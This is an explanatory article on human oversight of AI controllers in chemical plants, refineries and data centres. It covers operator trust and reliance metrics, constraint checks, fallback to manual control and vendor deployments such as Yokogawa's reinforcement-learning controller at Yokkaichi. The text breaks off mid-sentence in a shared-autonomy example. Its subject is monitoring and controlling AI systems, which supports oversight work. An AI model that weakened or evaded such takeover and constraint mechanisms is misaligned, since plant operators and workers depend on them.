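# Human oversight of AI in industrial plants: shared control, uncertainty displays and operator trust

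## What does an operator do when AI helps run a plant?

Human oversight of AI in industrial plants means keeping people in charge of chemical works, refineries, mills, power stations and assembly lines where software that has learned from data now predicts, advises or acts. The central figure is the operator, who monitors and controls a plant or machine during a shift, usually from a control room. Simple controllers have held temperatures and flows steady for generations, and the operator's job developed around them. Learned software differs from those controllers in that engineers did not write its rules one by one, so nobody can list in advance all the cases in which its output will be wrong.

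Oversight therefore depends partly on engineering (which commands the software may send, and what stops the plant if they are bad) and partly on psychology (whether the operator follows good output and rejects bad output). A distillation column, the tall steel vessel in which refineries and chemical plants separate liquids by boiling point, can illustrate both. Feed enters partway up. At the base, a steam-heated exchanger called the reboiler boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser, which cools it back to liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down over the trays and meets the rising vapour, so the lighter component gathers at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. More steam and reflux make the products purer, up to a point, but use more energy and push the column towards its limits.

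### From the valves to the safety system

The lowest layer of plant control consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and actuators, mostly valves, which change them. Automatic control loops connect the sensors to the actuators. A thermometer on one of the column's trays sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with a set point (the target value) and opens or closes the steam valve to reduce the difference. Other loops regulate the pressure, the liquid level at the base and the flow of reflux. Each loop controls one variable, but the loops interfere with each other. If someone raises the reflux, the trays cool, the temperature loop adds steam, and the vapour load rises as a side effect.

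The distributed control system (DCS) is the network of controllers and screens that connects the loops. The operator uses it to see the column, change a set point, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve directly. *Control systems*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes alarms as alerts to conditions that require timely action or assessment. In a severe disturbance, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, so HSE asks plants to rank and group them and suppress the minor ones.

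A separate safety system backs up the alarms with trips and interlocks. A trip detects that the process has passed a safe limit and drives the equipment to a safe state. If the column's pressure climbs too far, the trip shuts off the steam, regardless of the temperature loop's output. An interlock blocks dangerous commands from either the operator or the control system. For example, it might hold the steam valve shut while the condenser has no cooling water. HSE wants this protection to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control, because a fault common to both could disable both. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an article from a vendor of such systems, gives the usual order of events: the alarm alerts the operator, the safety system takes over if the operator cannot fix the problem, and relief valves, dikes and emergency services follow.

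The operator is thus one of the plant's layers of protection, and a fairly weak one. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a 2013 conference paper, points out that the response to an alarm is manual and open to human error, unlike the action of a relief valve or a safety system. According to HSE, analysts typically assume that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. Where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim one in a hundred at best. These are planning assumptions about safety-related actions, not measured error rates for people checking AI output. Still, a designer who relies on the operator to catch every problem with an AI system is relying on a layer of roughly this strength.

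### Normal running and upsets

In normal operation, the control loops move nearly all the valves. The operator watches for drift, such as steam use that rises for the same purity or a thermometer that reads differently from those nearby. They also adjust set points when the feed changes, prepare equipment for maintenance, talk to colleagues out in the plant who can look at a pump, and brief the next shift. Much of this work helps the operator maintain situation awareness, which is an understanding of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next.

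The operator's job changes during an upset. For example, the vapour flow in the column may rise until it holds liquid up on the trays, which engineers call flooding. The pressure difference between base and top climbs, the product goes off specification, and several alarms sound within a minute or two. The operator has to recognise that they all have one cause and then cut the steam or the feed, perhaps with some control loops in manual, before the column trips. A trip would be safe, but it would stop production, and restarting a column is slow and has its own hazards.

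The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends designing plants for this shift of work. A plant should be able to step down from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more operator involvement, to manual operation with no automation. Operators therefore do the largest share of the work when conditions are least familiar. Those conditions are also the rarest in the training data of a model built on months of steady running. This problem is called distribution shift, a change that makes current conditions differ from the data used to build or check a model.

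### Four roles for AI

AI can be used at almost any layer of a plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples from the lowest layer up. Some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies. Above these, models check DCS data for early signs of equipment trouble, and site-wide systems predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators. Large language models are mostly used higher still, in business systems, and CISA and its partners think these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

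For the operator, the layer matters less than what the software may do without asking. Four roles cover most cases.

| Role of the AI | On the distillation column | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| It informs | Estimates product purity between laboratory samples, or warns that flooding is likely | Diagnoses, decides and acts |
| It recommends | Proposes a 4% cut in steam | Decides and acts |
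| It acts after approval | Prepares the new steam set point and sends it once the operator confirms | Decides |
| It acts under supervision | Adjusts steam and reflux continuously within fixed limits | Watches, and steps in when necessary |

A decision aid informs the operator or recommends actions, but leaves the action to the operator. Software that sends commands to the plant is an AI controller, even if each command has to wait for approval. A takeover occurs when the operator replaces an AI controller's commands with his or her own.

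These roles condense an older and finer scale. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. Recommending corresponds to levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers a set of options, narrows them down, or suggests one. Acting after approval corresponds to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Acting under supervision corresponds to level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto, and level 7, where the computer acts and then always informs the human. From level 8 upwards, "supervision" describes the arrangement less and less well, since the computer reports what it has done only on request, only when its own program calls for a report, or never. A plain warning or estimate has no obvious place on the scale, which deals with decisions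 and actions.

Shneiderman, whose criticism Gao and colleagues also report, thinks that a single scale misleads because it assumes that every gain in automation must cost human control. He would measure the two separately. The column bears him out, at least in principle. An AI controller that moves the steam valve unaided, displays its next moves, stays within limits that the operator has set and gives way at one keystroke is highly automated and still under firm control. One that asks for approval forty times a shift may end up with less real oversight, because the operator stops reading the requests. (Psychologists would suspect automation bias here, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information.)

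Even so, there is a practical reason to treat AI that acts on the plant differently from AI that only gives advice. A plant can put a passive system's output through its existing procedures for approving changes, but an active system influences control directly, and CISA warns that a problem can then escalate before operators notice it. The agencies therefore want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. For the column, that means keeping the ordinary temperature loop in working order and making sure operators remember how to run the column with it.

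### Trust and reliance

Whichever role the software has, the result depends on how the operator responds to it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, is the source of the standard vocabulary for this response. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of following a decision aid's output or leaving an AI controller in control.

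In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust the column's decision aid and still not use it, because there is no time to open the screen or because opening it isn't worth the trouble. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust very highly.

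Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See call these misuse and disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefit. Recent studies instead use the terms over-reliance, for following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, for rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. These terms are narrower because they apply to a single piece of output, which makes cases easier to count.

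Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current situation. Lee and See split the idea into three parts. Calibration in their strict sense is the match between the level of trust and the capability of the automation. Resolution is how sharply trust differs between good and poor performance. If a decision aid slides from 95% right to 60% right and the operator's trust hardly moves, resolution is low. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. An operator with high specificity might trust the column's purity estimate in steady running, doubt it for an hour after a feed change, and judge the flooding warning separately. Specificity probably matters most in a plant, because a decision aid that is right 90% of the time over a year may be right far less often during the few hours of upset.

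They also sorted the information that trust can rest on into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The purity estimate's track record alone gives an operator little to go on when conditions are new, but an operator who also knows that the software infers purity from three tray temperatures can see at once that a failed thermometer will spoil the estimate.

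Calibrated trust is easy to confuse with calibrated confidence, which is a property of the software rather than the operator. Many models give each output a confidence score, an estimated probability that the output is correct. The scores are calibrated if outputs with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. An operator's trust is calibrated if they trust the software about as much as it deserves. Either can exist without the other. A flooding warning may carry well-calibrated probabilities while the operator treats 60% and 95% alike. Or the scores may run too high, but an experienced operator discounts them correctly, having learned that "95%" on this column means something nearer 70%.

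### Why the rate of agreement misleads

The simplest way to check reliance is to count, from the plant's logs, how often the operator accepts the software's recommendations. This count does not show whether the operator was right to accept them.

In a hypothetical case, a decision aid on the column makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. We assume that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation takes the right action instead, and that one who rejects a right recommendation takes a wrong action. Operator A accepts every recommendation, while operators B and C accept some and reject others.

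| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Total agreement | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 92 | 82 |

B and C each accept 88 of the software's 100 recommendations, but B makes 92 correct decisions (85 right recommendations accepted and 7 wrong ones rejected) and C makes 82 (80 and 2). C over-relies on the software more often than B, accepting 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations against B's 3. C also under-relies on it more often, rejecting 10 of the 90 right ones against B's 5. A, who accepts every recommendation unread, makes 90 correct decisions, 8 more than C.

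The share of correct decisions is not enough either. Operator A got 90 out of 100 right without exercising any oversight, and if the software's accuracy fell to 60%, A's would too. The counts also treat every decision as equally important. On a real column, accepting one recommendation that floods the trays could easily do more harm than rejecting a dozen that would each have saved a little steam. The assumption about rejections also favors the operators, since a person can reject bad advice and then take a different wrong action.

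### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measure it from people's behavior, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Of these, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. Eight report how often people agree with the AI, and eight report how often they switch their decision after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement rates, switching rates and questionnaire scores for trust do not show whether reliance was appropriate.

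Ten of the studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which judges people by whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice, as in the table above. This measure doesn't account for what a person would have done without the advice. B accepted 85 right recommendations, but she might have taken most of those actions anyway.

Another ten studies address this with a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The participant decides alone, then sees the advice, then makes a final decision. Researchers then calculate two ratios, using only cases where the advice could have made a difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person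 was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Invented figures for operator B show what the ratios add. In the 90 cases where the recommendation was right, she would have chosen the right action on her own in 70 and the wrong one in 20. The advice led her to the right action in 15 of those 20, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the 10 cases where the recommendation was wrong, she had the right action in mind beforehand in 8 and kept to it in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 87.5%. She would have been right 78 times on her own, the software alone 90 times, and the two together 92. In 72 of her 88 agreements with the software, she would have done the same thing without its advice.

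The remaining two studies follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology helped or harmed the decision. Their scheme names every combination of first decision, advice and final decision, including the odd case in which a person first decides correctly, receives correct advice and then makes the wrong final decision.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a control room. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured one-off encounters, whereas an operator may work with the same software for years and will change habits over that time. The metrics also assume that a recommendation is either right or wrong and that a person can only accept or reject it, but an operator advised to cut the steam by 4% can cut it by 2% and wait.

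The two-step method is also hard to use in a plant because it requires a first judgement. Operators seldom record one, since the software's estimate is already on the screen when they look. A training simulator can hold the advice back until the operator has committed to an answer, but this usually isn't possible on a running column. When an operator rejects a recommendation on a running column, nobody sees what would have happened if it had been followed, so in many cases nobody can say afterwards whether the rejection was a mistake.

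Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy the system is, measure how much people rely on it, and draw conclusions about trust from that. The objection seems right, and Lee and See's own distinction between attitude and behaviour supports it. C's 88 acceptances could come from trust in the software, fatigue, or a site rule that requires a written reason for every rejection. Retraining C to be more sceptical would not address fatigue or the rule. To find out whether operators trust the system, a plant has to ask them what they think of it and record their answers separately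 from what they do with it.

Benk and Sokol think calibrating trust suits problems whose options and possible states people can list in advance. They point out that the idea arose from work with operators of automated systems, often in industry. Trimming the steam on a steady column is close to this kind of problem. In an unfamiliar upset, however, people can't list everything in advance, and the best move may be to send someone to look at the condenser, wait for a laboratory sample, or bring the column to a safe idle while people work out what is wrong. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations does not record any of these actions.

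## How much control do plants give to AI today, and what do operators keep?

Most public information about AI in working plants comes from the companies that sell the software and the plants that bought it. These companies describe their safeguards in reasonable detail, including the limits on what the software may do and how the plant returns to ordinary control. They also publish savings figures, which are of very uneven quality. They have published little about what operators do while the software is running, which is the information most needed to judge oversight.

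### Forecasting alarms

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is a decision aid built on the company's DCS. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) explains that it combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. In a Honeywell article, *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) says the operator sees a summary and a guided response. Because the assistant only advises, its failures are fairly mild. The ordinary alarm should still sound if the assistant misses a problem, and a false warning takes up some of the operator's time and attention.

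Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. In early results from the delayed coker, a unit that cracks very heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke, the system forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Ford now gives "up to 10 minutes" for the same refinery, and Automation World gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron. These figures don't quite agree, but a bigger problem is that they all describe forecasts that came true. Five correct warnings would be very useful if the system had issued six in total, but if it had issued sixty, operators would learn to ignore the screen. Neither article reports how many warnings were false or how many alarms came without a warning.

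At Chevron's El Segundo refinery, Honeywell's software displays guidance and recommended actions in the control console once a critical alarm reaches its limit, according to *Why 2026 Will Redefine Manufacturing Autonomy*, ManufacturingTomorrow's interview with the Honeywell executive Rahul Negi. The operator still has to carry out those actions.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best-documented AI controller in a chemical plant is probably the one running a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' works in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR until April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level has to stay steady, and the column should use as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. These aims compete, and rain or a cold night makes both harder to meet.

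The plant had tried ordinary control loops, known as PID control, and advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the loops' set points. Neither solved the problem, so operators moved two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system vendor Yokogawa. In the article, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says the company looked for a task like this because it did not want to replace loops that already worked.

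Yokogawa's controller is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so FKDPP learned on a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. For instance, the designers must decide how much steam is worth using to prevent a small fluctuation in the level.

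The engineers then checked the trained model against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it behaved when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data to see whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further.

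For the next six months the model only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If the recommendations came every 15 minutes, the operators' old interval, they would have reviewed roughly 17,000. A log of those reviews would show which recommendations experienced operators rejected and whether they rejected fewer as the months passed. Yokogawa and ENEOS have described this phase several times without giving acceptance or rejection figures.

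On 17 January 2022 the companies gave FKDPP direct control. It sends valve positions through CENTUM VP, the Yokogawa DCS that already ran the plant. Most supervisory software adjusts set points and lets an ordinary control loop move the valve, so FKDPP controls the equipment more directly than usual. Fixed rules limit its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in place. Operators can stop it at any time. Yokogawa also lists planned responses to an AI malfunction but does not describe them. It says that operators monitor the process, but little about what they see on the screen.

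FKDPP ran the column for 35 days (840 hours). According to Sakura, no manual takeover occurred and no product was off-specification. Yokogawa itself made a slightly weaker claim in 2022, that "basically, no human intervention was required."

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer interview, one of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. No operator took over, but some apparently wanted to. They had the means to stop the controller, yet seem to have felt they needed permission. That is understandable in a closely watched trial, but in a real fault the phone call could delay the response by minutes. The trial's good results suggest that stopping the AI would have been under-reliance, though the operators could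 not have known this when they called.

A 35-day run is also short for judging how often operators need to take over. If the need arises at random and at a constant rate, seeing no takeovers in $n$ days is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about $3/n$ per day. For 35 days, that upper limit is about one takeover every 12 days.

ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and cut steam use and CO2 emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the plant's total use. It also compares two different periods, on a column that ENEOS chose because manual control left room for improvement. The saving may well be real, but it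 is a poor predictor of savings on other columns.

Yokogawa also says that the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. This would be useful evidence about distribution shift, since the modified column differs slightly from the original. However, according to the customer interview, a new and more stable version of the model began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" may allow for some retuning. Yokogawa's claim needs more detail before another plant relies on it.

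Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. That would be far stronger evidence than the 35 days if ENEOS published what it counts as a model-related problem and how often operators stopped the AI.

Staff said in the interview that if things go wrong they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." On most columns, this would mean handing the valves to an automatic loop. No loop could do the job on this column, so normal operation meant an operator adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. After four years, some of the people on shift may have little recent practice at this. The accounts do not mention refresher training or periods of manual operation to maintain the skill.

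### Several controllers at Fadhili

Aramco and Yokogawa have deployed several FKDPP controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers run the acid gas removal unit, where an amine solution absorbs carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from raw gas. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a control failure here could do more harm than one that makes a batch of butadiene impure.

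Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a cautious installation. Engineers trained the controllers on a detailed simulator and tested their response to many disturbances, including their behaviour close to operating limits. They then introduced the controllers in one part of the unit after another, and finally integrated them with the existing CENTUM VP system, leaving its safety functions and interlocks intact. The article does not explain who may switch a controller off or what then takes over. This matters more here than at Yokkaichi because there are several controllers and parts of a process unit affect each other, so an operator who stops one controller needs to know how the others will respond.

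Preliminary results are reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. These were reported for a working plant, but the article gives no baseline or comparison period. It also mentions a "substantial reduction in manual interventions" without a number. Even a number would be hard to interpret, since operators may intervene less because the process is steadier or because they have stopped checking it closely.

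Engineer Live also claims that the controllers can adapt to scenarios outside their training. Yokogawa more modestly defines its autonomous controllers as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent." Neither source offers a test of how far they can adapt, which an operator at Fadhili would want to know.

### Correcting faults at Ruwais

In a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, Honeywell's AI software was supposed to recognise abnormal situations and correct them. That is a different kind of authority from making small adjustments to a running process, as the Yokkaichi controller does.

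Honeywell and Borouge announced the project in June 2025, promising the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). The pilot they completed was narrower. ManufacturingTomorrow quotes Negi as saying that it could operate a furnace and a gas redistillation unit in specific failure scenarios, without human intervention and within defined safety parameters. Ford describes the same pilot as running "with minimal operator oversight," which may not mean the same thing. The pilot tested supervised control if an operator watched and was ready to step in, but a more autonomous form of control if nobody was watching closely.

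Using AI in upsets conflicts with NIST's advice to reduce automation in an emergency. The advantage of AI is that once it detects a fault with a known remedy, it can apply the remedy in seconds, while an operator would still be reading through the alarms. But if its diagnosis is wrong, the operator has to deal with both the original fault and the effects of the wrong correction, in less time. Specific failure scenarios are also easier for AI because engineers can prepare for them, so the pilot's results would be weak evidence of how it would handle a fault nobody had anticipated.

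Honeywell has turned this work into a product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions and includes the Operations Assistant. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, Honeywell plans to release it commercially in the third quarter of 2026, and the software can widen an operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This is attractive to companies losing older staff, but it would also mean that operators who know less about the plant have to watch more of it and notice the software's mistakes.

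The figures for Ruwais are estimates of potential gains. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. The announcement gives no baseline, duration or count of faults handled correctly or incorrectly. A trial on two units could hardly have measured a change in downtime for a whole site. Borouge says it will next demonstrate the potential further and assess whether to extend the technology, which is hard to reconcile with Honeywell's claim that Experion Cognition "brings autonomous control rooms into production."

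These accounts don't describe how an operator at Ruwais takes back control or what the plant falls back on if the AI fails. Ford argues that companies should spell out which actions AI may take itself, which it may only suggest, and when a person or the older control system overrides it. That seems right, and it would help if Honeywell published the rules it used in its own pilot.

### DeepMind's cooling controllers

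Google moved from AI advice to AI control several years earlier, in its data-centre cooling systems. From 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind supplied recommendations, which data-centre operators vetted and implemented. The operators learned some useful practices from the system but said that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the energy savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the direct controller that followed.

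Every five minutes, that controller took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It eliminated any action in which it had low confidence, then chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. DeepMind's system checked the chosen action against constraints that the operators had defined, and the data centre's local control system checked it again against its own. If the controller still violated a constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the site's existing rules. DeepMind also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result.

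Gamble and Gao report that average savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, measured against the data centres' performance before AI control. They do not report how often operators left AI control, or how often either check rejected an action.

A much more rigorous test followed in two commercial facilities, with the building-controls company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated daily between their AI controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. They discarded data from the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within its limits about as well as Trane's rules did. These savings are much smaller than 30%, though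 Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, which probably made them harder to beat. The AI controller's advantage shrank in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment ran close to capacity and left the controller fewer choices.

The paper also shows how a controller can discard actions it is unsure about. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks on the same data and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. For each possible action, the networks predict every reading that has a limit, and the controller calculates their average prediction $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Where the limit is a maximum $u$, the action survives only if

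$$\mu + \sigma \le u.$$

If the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F, an action with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F passes, because the two add up to 44.7°F. An action with a prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.0°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F, although its expected temperature is lower. Among the actions that pass, the controller usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it instead favours promising actions with uncertain predictions to collect data, so operators will sometimes see it experiment on purpose.

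The limits were hard to write down because the facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. The team ended up with 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes these conflicted and left no permitted action, and control returned to Trane's rules. Operating limits also contain human errors, and someone has to maintain them. Luo and colleagues found that the limits sometimes forbade actions that Trane's own controller took routinely, and they worked with Trane to relax them.

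Another of their findings applies to any plant that wants to turn a decision aid into an AI controller. Some of the early models predicted well while making almost no use of the control actions, because Trane's rules had made the same choices so consistently that the historical data showed little about the effects of other choices. Such a model might be adequate for a forecast on a screen, but not for a controller, which has to predict the effect of an action in order to choose it. The team had to write separate tests, based on engineers' knowledge of the equipment, to check that the predictions responded correctly when, say, a chiller was switched off.

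The system was designed to make the AI easier to turn off than to turn back on. It returned to Trane's rules automatically if the AI violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team or Trane could also disable the AI whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After such a manual stop, only a person at Trane could turn it back on. This seems a better default than requiring operators to get permission before stopping the AI.

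The results of this work are less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane work as two live field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. The industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy.

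### What the companies have published about operators

The accounts above contain the following information about takeovers, operator errors and trust.

| Deployment | Takeovers or stops | Operator errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations Assistant (Honeywell) | Not applicable, since it only advises; no count of rejected advice | None | None |
| Yokkaichi (ENEOS, Yokogawa) | None in 35 days; no count for the following four years | None | Staff remarks in a vendor's interview |
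| Fadhili (Aramco, Yokogawa) | "Substantial reduction" in interventions, no number | None | None |
| Ruwais (Borouge, Honeywell) | None | None | None |
| Data centres (Google, DeepMind) | None | None | One operator's favourable remark |
| Commercial cooling (DeepMind, Trane) | Rules for stopping the AI, but no count of stops | None | None |

None of the companies measured trust systematically. The closest to a measurement is an answer from a staff member at Yokkaichi, who put the current model's reliability at "100%." The answer suggests goodwill towards the project, but it is slightly worrying as evidence of calibrated trust, because no controller is 100% reliable. Ford calls operator trust an engineering requirement, but his article reports no measurement of it.

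So rates of over-reliance and under-reliance cannot be calculated for any of these plants. The companies may well hold the data, since DCS logs normally record when someone changes a control mode. The six months of recommendations at Yokkaichi would have been especially informative. Companies can have commercial reasons not to publish such data. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few data-centre companies with experience of specialised AI are reluctant to share their results for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and that the lack of case studies is slowing adoption.

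### Industrial users who withhold authority

In the same survey, run in April and May 2026, the Uptime Institute asked data-centre owners and managers which operational decisions they would allow AI to make if it were adequately trained. In 2026, 613 people answered the question, compared with 630 in 2025.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
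| Control equipment, such as cooling set points | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed tasks | 6% | 9% |

Only 31% of respondents to Uptime's survey would let AI do roughly what DeepMind's controller was doing in 2018, even though the task as described in the survey keeps the AI within ranges set in advance. Uptime treats these answers as a measure of trust, but it asked respondents what they would allow, and many have probably never used such a system. Dubie, in *Network World*, quotes survey co-author Jacqueline Davis as saying that much of the industry is "nowhere near" ready to hand many control tasks to AI.

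Surveys of manufacturers support the same conclusion, though their questions differed. IoT Analytics found in 2026 that process manufacturers had most often deployed smart sensors, process automation and advanced process control, and were still exploring other technologies, including AI optimisation. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 42% of participants reported using machine learning, but only 18% reported using physical AI or closed-loop systems, a category that can include robots.

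Plants are also cautious about letting AI change the networks that connect their equipment. The Finnish outlet ETN reports on a market survey by the IT company Advania, whose network director, Timo Lindfors, knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He wants AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. This demand is sensible but harder to meet in a chemical plant, where ruined product cannot be restored the way a router's old settings often can.

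Vendors sometimes give a very different impression. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* quotes an executive at Schneider Electric, which sells automation, as saying that organisations "already report operating at 70% autonomy." The figure is self-reported and probably does not refer to learned controllers. A company could reasonably call a refinery 70% autonomous if ordinary control loops moved nearly all the valves, even if the refinery used no AI.

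Most companies that intend to hand over control are doing so in stages, as ENEOS did. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* describes the plans of the German chemical manufacturer Evonik, which is working with Siemens. New functions will first observe or advise, then "graduate" to direct control within defined safety boundaries. Evonik has not said what a function must achieve to graduate, or whether the operators who have worked with it will have a say in the decision.

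## How do operators share control with a machine that learns from them?

In the plants described so far, either the operator or the AI controller moves a given valve at any one moment. Robotics researchers have tried shared autonomy, in which both shape the commands that a machine carries out. In many recent designs, the controller also learns from the operator's corrections, whereas the controller at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator. Almost all the evidence on shared autonomy comes from robot arms in laboratories and simulators, where a failed attempt usually means a dropped part. Researchers can start again within seconds, but operators can't recover a flooded column that quickly.

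### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to average the two commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review of robots for healthcare, give the usual rule:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{operator}} + a\,u_{\text{controller}}$$

Here $u$ is the command the machine carries out, such as a velocity, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The operator has full control at $a = 0$ and the controller has full control at $a = 1$.

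Some designs fix $a$ in advance. Others raise it as the controller becomes surer of the operator's goal. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer a robot arm holding a plug towards one of two sockets. The controller can align the plug more precisely than the operator, but it doesn't know which socket the operator wants, so it starts with a belief of 50% in each. The operator then pushes left. If that push is four times as likely from someone aiming for the left socket, Bayes' rule gives

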